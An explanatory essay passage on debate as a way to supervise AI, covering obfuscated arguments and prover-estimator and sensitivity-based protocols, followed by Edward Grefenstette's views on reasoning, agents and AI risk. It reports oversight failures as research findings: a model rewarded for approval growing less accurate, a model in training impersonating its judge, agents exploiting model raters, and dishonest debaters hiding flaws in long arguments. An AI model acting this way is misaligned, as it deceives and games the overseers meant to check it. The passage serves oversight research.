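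In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The difference may be due to the amount of optimisation. Over a long training run, Alice has time to find the weaknesses of a critic that never changes, and choosing among 50 ready-made solutions cannot reproduce that process. Arcadia Alignment's main experiments also covered only 28 problems.

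### Persuasion without an opponent

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. Alice's training without Bob has the same structure, with an AI model as the judge. Rewarding her for approval eventually made her less accurate, which fits Khan and colleagues' finding that judges did worse as consultants became more persuasive. Because Alice could choose her own answer, her result also suggests that forcing consultants to defend false answers was not the only reason for that finding.

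Results of this kind do not test debate. If a persuasive chatbot misleads its users, that is evidence about persuasion when nobody argues back.

### Arguments too long to refute

The debates in these experiments were short, and a capable opponent could often find the flaw in a false argument. But in the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, a dishonest debater can easily produce a false argument that its opponent could refute only with an impractical amount of work.

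In an invented example, Alice says that a new drug is safe and supports this with 1,000 statements about its effects on different cells, all of which have to be true. Bob has good reason to think the drug is harmful, so he expects at least one statement to be false, but neither he nor Alice knows which. If only one is false and Bob challenges one at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The judge cannot accept Bob's word that there must be a mistake somewhere, because he could say the same about a sound argument.

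The 2018 proposal avoided this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. In its prime-counting example, Bob could always count the primes himself and see which half was wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true, so he no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice then picks a claim whose estimate she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she does not know where the flaw is either, she will struggle to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

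The method requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny errors in the estimates. The argument about the drug is unstable. If Bob gives each of the 1,000 statements a 99.9% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all are true is about 37%. At 99.99% each, it is about 90%. Nobody could judge the statements precisely enough to choose between 99.9% and 99.99%.

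*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes two other weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. That method guarantees honest answers only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on how Alice cheats, which makes training harder. Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, designed a protocol without these weaknesses. Alice again divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose one of the smaller claims for further debate.

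Suppose that a claim counts as true if most published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, the real share is at most half, so she is lying about at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random from the two thirds that she says support it, and his chance of picking a lie is at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If Alice had said that 50 of 99 papers supported the claim, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new protocol, he can win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive. He could make the same objection to the 1,000 statements about the drug.

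Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, called fractional block sensitivity, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. If Alice's original claim is false, Bob's chance of following a lie through d levels of debate is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 debates would expose Alice with at least 99% probability. Checking every branch would mean examining 99³, or 970,299, claims.

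The protocol also excludes true claims supported only by fragile arguments, such as a long series of judgements that must all be correct. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Their proofs assume that the human verdict on the last small claim is correct, although Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that rhetoric can influence such verdicts.

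## What has Grefenstette said about reasoning, agents and AI risk?

Speaking for himself, Grefenstette has said much more about language, reasoning and the uses of AI than about how to supervise it. He gave his fullest answers on 7 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when he took questions on Reddit for two hours under the username egrefen. He was then head of machine learning at Cohere. Since he moved to Google DeepMind, his known statements have mostly been short posts and job advertisements. His recorded views on AI risk therefore predate the debate paper and may have changed.

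### Plausibility and truth

One reader asked him whether LLMs are anything more than parrots. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who argued that language models string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Grefenstette replied that a simple underlying mechanism is no reason to rule out more complex abilities. He saw the same weakness in John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules. The man's lack of understanding does not settle whether the whole system understands Chinese.

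This reply removes one reason for doubting that models can reason, but it gives no evidence that they do. Grefenstette still considered it healthy scepticism to worry that people read too much into impressive demonstrations, or that models state falsehoods as fact.

In 2023, Grefenstette told Analytics India Magazine that developers train models to produce what is plausible given their training data, and that "plausibility is different from truth". Because plausible answers are often true, users come to expect the truth. He was talking about medical uses, where he wanted the public to learn that plausible but false answers are an intrinsic risk. Debate is meant to address the same problem, but at the time he suggested public education and, in the Reddit session, models that look things up before they answer.

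He also said there that LLMs are not conscious, because he does not think people are either. He added that if "consciousness" is only a word for how a system interacts with the world, an LLM might be "a little bit conscious", but so is a keyboard.

### Understanding what people imply

Grefenstette credits Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work for his view that nobody can fully separate what words mean from how people use them. In December 2022, he said that even the most human-like models fell well short of people in this respect. He cited a study he had written with Laura Ruis, Akbir Khan and Tim Rocktäschel, all later co-authors of the debate paper, and two other researchers.

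*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models understand answers that only imply yes or no. For example, if Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday and he says "I have to work", he means no. The researchers showed each model the exchange with two endings, "which means no" and "which means yes". The model was right if it gave the correct ending the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. OpenAI did not provide these probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so those models had to write "yes" or "no".

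The test used 600 exchanges and six wordings of the task. Five people also answered each question.

| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples | Five examples with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot (trained on dialogue) | 53.4% | 53.3% | not tested |
| GPT-3 | 57.7% | 68.7% | not reported |
| Cohere base model | 58.5% | 65.1% | not reported |
| Cohere instruction-trained model | 60.2% | 75.4% | 75.3% |
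| GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| People, on average | 86.2% | | |

The cleanest comparison is between the two Cohere models, which are the same size. The second is a version of the first that was trained further on varied instructions, each written for a single example. With five examples in the prompt, it scored about ten percentage points higher. Ruis and colleagues conclude that such training matters for understanding implied meaning, but they could not test this on OpenAI's models because the company kept its methods secret.

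Written reasoning helped GPT-4 with some of the harder exchanges. In one, somebody asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it." The implied answer is yes, though the bus may not be dependable. GPT-4 got this wrong under all six wordings when it answered directly, and right under five when it reasoned first.

These results made Grefenstette's remark out of date within months. The study was originally titled "Large language models are not zero-shot communicators", meaning that they fail without examples in the prompt. It still has that title in the notes to MLST's *Prof. Edward Grefenstette*, a podcast interview from February 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and in the revised study it does as well as the average person. However, the test covers only yes-or-no answers, so it would miss some of what people imply. For example, if Juan lets Esther use his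 stapler by handing her his office key, he also implies that the stapler is in the office and that the door is locked.

### Where reasoning comes from

On 20 November 2024, Grefenstette wrote that LLMs can clearly solve some reasoning problems, whether or not one accepts that they reason. He asked how they learn to do it and pointed to a new study he had co-authored.

A model that correctly answers (7 − 4) × 7 may have seen the answer in its training data, or it may have learned a method that works for other numbers too. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart by finding the documents that had most affected each answer. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones on two-step arithmetic, the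 slope of a line, or linear equations.

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, train the model again and see how much less likely the answer becomes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so the researchers estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, f for the log-probability of the answer and L for the model's prediction error on the document. The last term, ∇L, shows how the parameters would have to change to alter that error. H⁻¹ adjusts this for the rest of the training data, and ∇f converts the resulting parameter change into a change in the answer's probability. H is far too large to compute exactly, so the researchers approximated it. They scored 5 million documents for every question and divided each score by the answer's information content to compare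 questions.

If a model has learned a method, the same documents should help with many questions of the same kind. Ruis and colleagues found this pattern in the mathematical questions. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions similarly. Factual questions mostly depended on different documents from one another. The pattern mostly disappeared for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning.

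They next searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. For the smaller model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions but to only two of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, they found the answers to 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. Documents outside the top 500 contained steps of the answers to 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so absence from the data does not explain the difference, at least for arithmetic. Documents that showed the method did rank highly. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope.

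The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the study may have missed rare documents that mattered most to the models' answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant and had such consistent influence. They describe their results as evidence, not proof, and do not deny that models sometimes retrieve memorised answers. Their questions were also very easy. The study is evidence against the idea that models only repeat what they have read, but it does not settle Bender and Gebru's point about meaning.

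### Building and measuring agents

On 19 November 2024, Grefenstette began an eleven-part thread by saying that agents had become popular because people had realised that software can treat a model's output as instructions, such as calls to other programs, instead of displaying it as text. He then asked what challenges remained.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent has done its job well. Suppose a company wants an agent to book business trips. Success might mean that the traveller arrives on time and within budget, and that the agent buys nothing without permission. Software can check the price and arrival time, but deciding whether the itinerary is sensible takes judgement, so the developers might have a second model rate itineraries and compare its ratings with people's. They would then need realistic requests, including vague ones and trips with a cancelled flight.

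Using a model as the rater raises the oversight problem again on a smaller scale, because an agent can learn to exploit the model that stands in for a person. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model in training exploited its judge by impersonating it. Human ratings have problems too. In the Reddit session, Grefenstette called human evaluation a moving target and compared it to alchemy. Cohere used cheaper automatic measures to decide which models were worth showing to people.

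Some tests don't need raters because they check only the result. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can fix real software bugs by checking whether the repaired program works. This reveals little about how the agent behaved while fixing the bugs.

Developers now have many more tests. Chen (2026), in *The Art & Science of Benchmarking Agents*, discusses Terminal-Bench, which gives agents tasks on a computer's command line, and ARC-AGI-3, which puts them in unfamiliar games without instructions. He wants future tests to cover long projects inside organisations and whether agents follow an organisation's policies. Sala, in a 2026 talk with the same title, said that the ability to measure AI had fallen behind the ability to develop it. Both speakers represent Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing models, so they have a commercial interest in saying this. But *Conjecture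 Machines*, published in July 2026 by Grefenstette's own company, Google DeepMind, describes a similar problem. It names the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that agents raise for science funders and policymakers.

Tests written in advance may also miss problems, because people do not always use a product as its makers intended. Koc (2026), in *Malleable Evals*, recalls wearing virtual-reality goggles for three hours when the label said five minutes, then vomiting for three more hours. He recommends building new tests from records of what agents and their users do. In other fields, the obstacle is slow, expensive feedback. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, points out that an agent can try millions of moves in a game, whereas every attempt with a robot or a laboratory experiment takes time and money. Yang proposes letting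 agents practise in a learned simulation.

Grefenstette has repeatedly said that he wants agents to help people instead of replacing them. In July 2025, he advertised for researchers to build agents that "help humans do humans things better", and he had used similar language in March 2025 and September 2023. These were recruitment notices, so he stated the aim without explaining how the team would measure it or what it would decline to build. He gave the same aim in his Reddit answers, but added that developers should avoid automating jobs away "at least in the short term". His latest known talk, *Open Problems and Interesting Directions for Open-Ended Agents*, was at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS on 7 December 2025.

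### Human-level AI

When Analytics India Magazine asked Grefenstette in 2023 about the race to human-level AI, he answered, "I qualify myself as a sceptic". He explained that human intelligence is not completely general, because it is fitted to what helped people survive. He added that physics and biology allow for greater intelligence than humans have. His scepticism therefore seems to have been more about whether human intelligence is the right target, or whether companies were close to it, than about whether machines could ever surpass people.

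In December 2022, Grefenstette said that people's main remaining advantage over machines was adapting quickly to new tasks, and that he did not expect machines to match it very soon. He argued that people owe this ability to evolution and millions of years of varied experience, for which current training methods were a poor substitute. A month earlier, *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) had argued that the main difficulty was no longer how to train models but how to find the right data for them to learn from.

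That forecast has held up fairly well. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that getting AI to learn continuously "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). According to Chen, the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that year also showed a sharp gap between people and the leading models.

Other remarks from the same session have aged badly. Grefenstette said it was still unclear whether machines would match people's ability to pose and solve new mathematical problems. By February 2026, Yang was describing agents as superhuman in mathematics and coding. Grefenstette also said that societies of specialised agents were not yet possible. In early 2026, large numbers of agents began posting to one another on the website Moltbook, which Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) describes as the first "agent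 ecology" to combine scale with real-world messiness. Moltbook is looser than the division of labour he had in mind, but it shows how quickly agents began to interact outside the laboratory.

By late 2024, Grefenstette sounded less sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with human-level abilities across most tasks. On 18 November, he wrote that "everything is a minmax game" and that better minmax objectives would lead to AGI, "whatever that means for you". In a minmax game, one player tries to raise a score that the other tries to lower. Debate has this structure, but he was writing about making AI more capable and did not mention supervision. Three weeks later, he advised researchers to be "constructively skeptical" about LLMs by building with them, finding where they fail and checking whether the failure lasts.

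His colleagues have since become more definite about timing. Hassabis estimated in an April 2026 interview that AGI would arrive around 2030 (*Demis Hassabis*, 2026). The definition of AGI is less settled. In the talk *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini evaluations team, proposes profiling a system's strengths and weaknesses and calls this an initial step.

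### Risk

When a reader in the Reddit session asked Grefenstette for his biggest concerns about AI, he said he did not want to dismiss existential fears but had "little time for the whole killer AI story line", since people are already experts at destroying each other. He had just as little time for the debate over longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a leading moral priority. He worried more that AI would disrupt the economy too fast for people and professions to adapt, as machines had in the industrial revolution. He had no easy answers, and said he could "only hope" that developers would build tools to assist workers instead of replacing them.

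Another reader objected to those words and compared Grefenstette to Miles Dyson, the engineer in *Terminator 2* whose work leads to a machine uprising. The reader said that someone who continues in the field should have a better answer than hope, and that perhaps Grefenstette should be brave enough to admit that his life's work was a mistake. Grefenstette called this "a good callout" that deserved reflection and promised to come back to it, but the archived session contains no further reply.

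Elsewhere in the session, he said he feared human misuse more than the tools themselves. When a reader raised faked images and text, he called for more funding for countermeasures and wanted AI safety research to focus on this "real problem" rather than "the x-risk crap", meaning work on existential risk. He opposed banning research in these areas because the technology was already out, but thought all scientists should consider how others might misuse their work. When asked about an off switch for a superhuman intelligence, he only joked about making it read Elon Musk's Twitter feed.

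In 2023, Grefenstette told Analytics India Magazine that technologists could not resolve the ethical questions around AI alone. He said governments had to regulate the technology and the public had to learn about it, but he did not say what the regulation should require.

The best reason for his emphasis is that misuse and economic disruption can do great harm even if every model does exactly what its user wants, so solving the technical problem of control would not prevent fraud or job losses. Societies have also lived through both kinds of harm before and can study what helped. In at least one profession, change has come at the speed that worried him. Google DeepMind wrote in July 2026 that agents had transformed coding within a year. In 2022, Grefenstette expected such tools to change programmers' work radically long before they replaced programmers, if they ever did, because somebody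 still has to specify the program and check the result.

But the case for taking existential risk seriously does not depend on a killer AI. If supervisors cannot tell a true answer from one that is only plausible, they may unintentionally train a capable system to deceive them, then give it responsibilities because it seems honest. This danger is no smaller because people are already good at destroying each other. It is also connected to the problems Grefenstette preferred to discuss, since fast progress leaves developers less time to find such faults and workers less time to adapt.

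The concern does not depend on longtermism either. In November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, warned that AI could cause a serious large-scale incident that year or the next, according to LiFO's *Τζέφρι Χίντον* (2026). His forecast may prove wrong, but anyone who accepts it has reason to act for the sake of people alive today.
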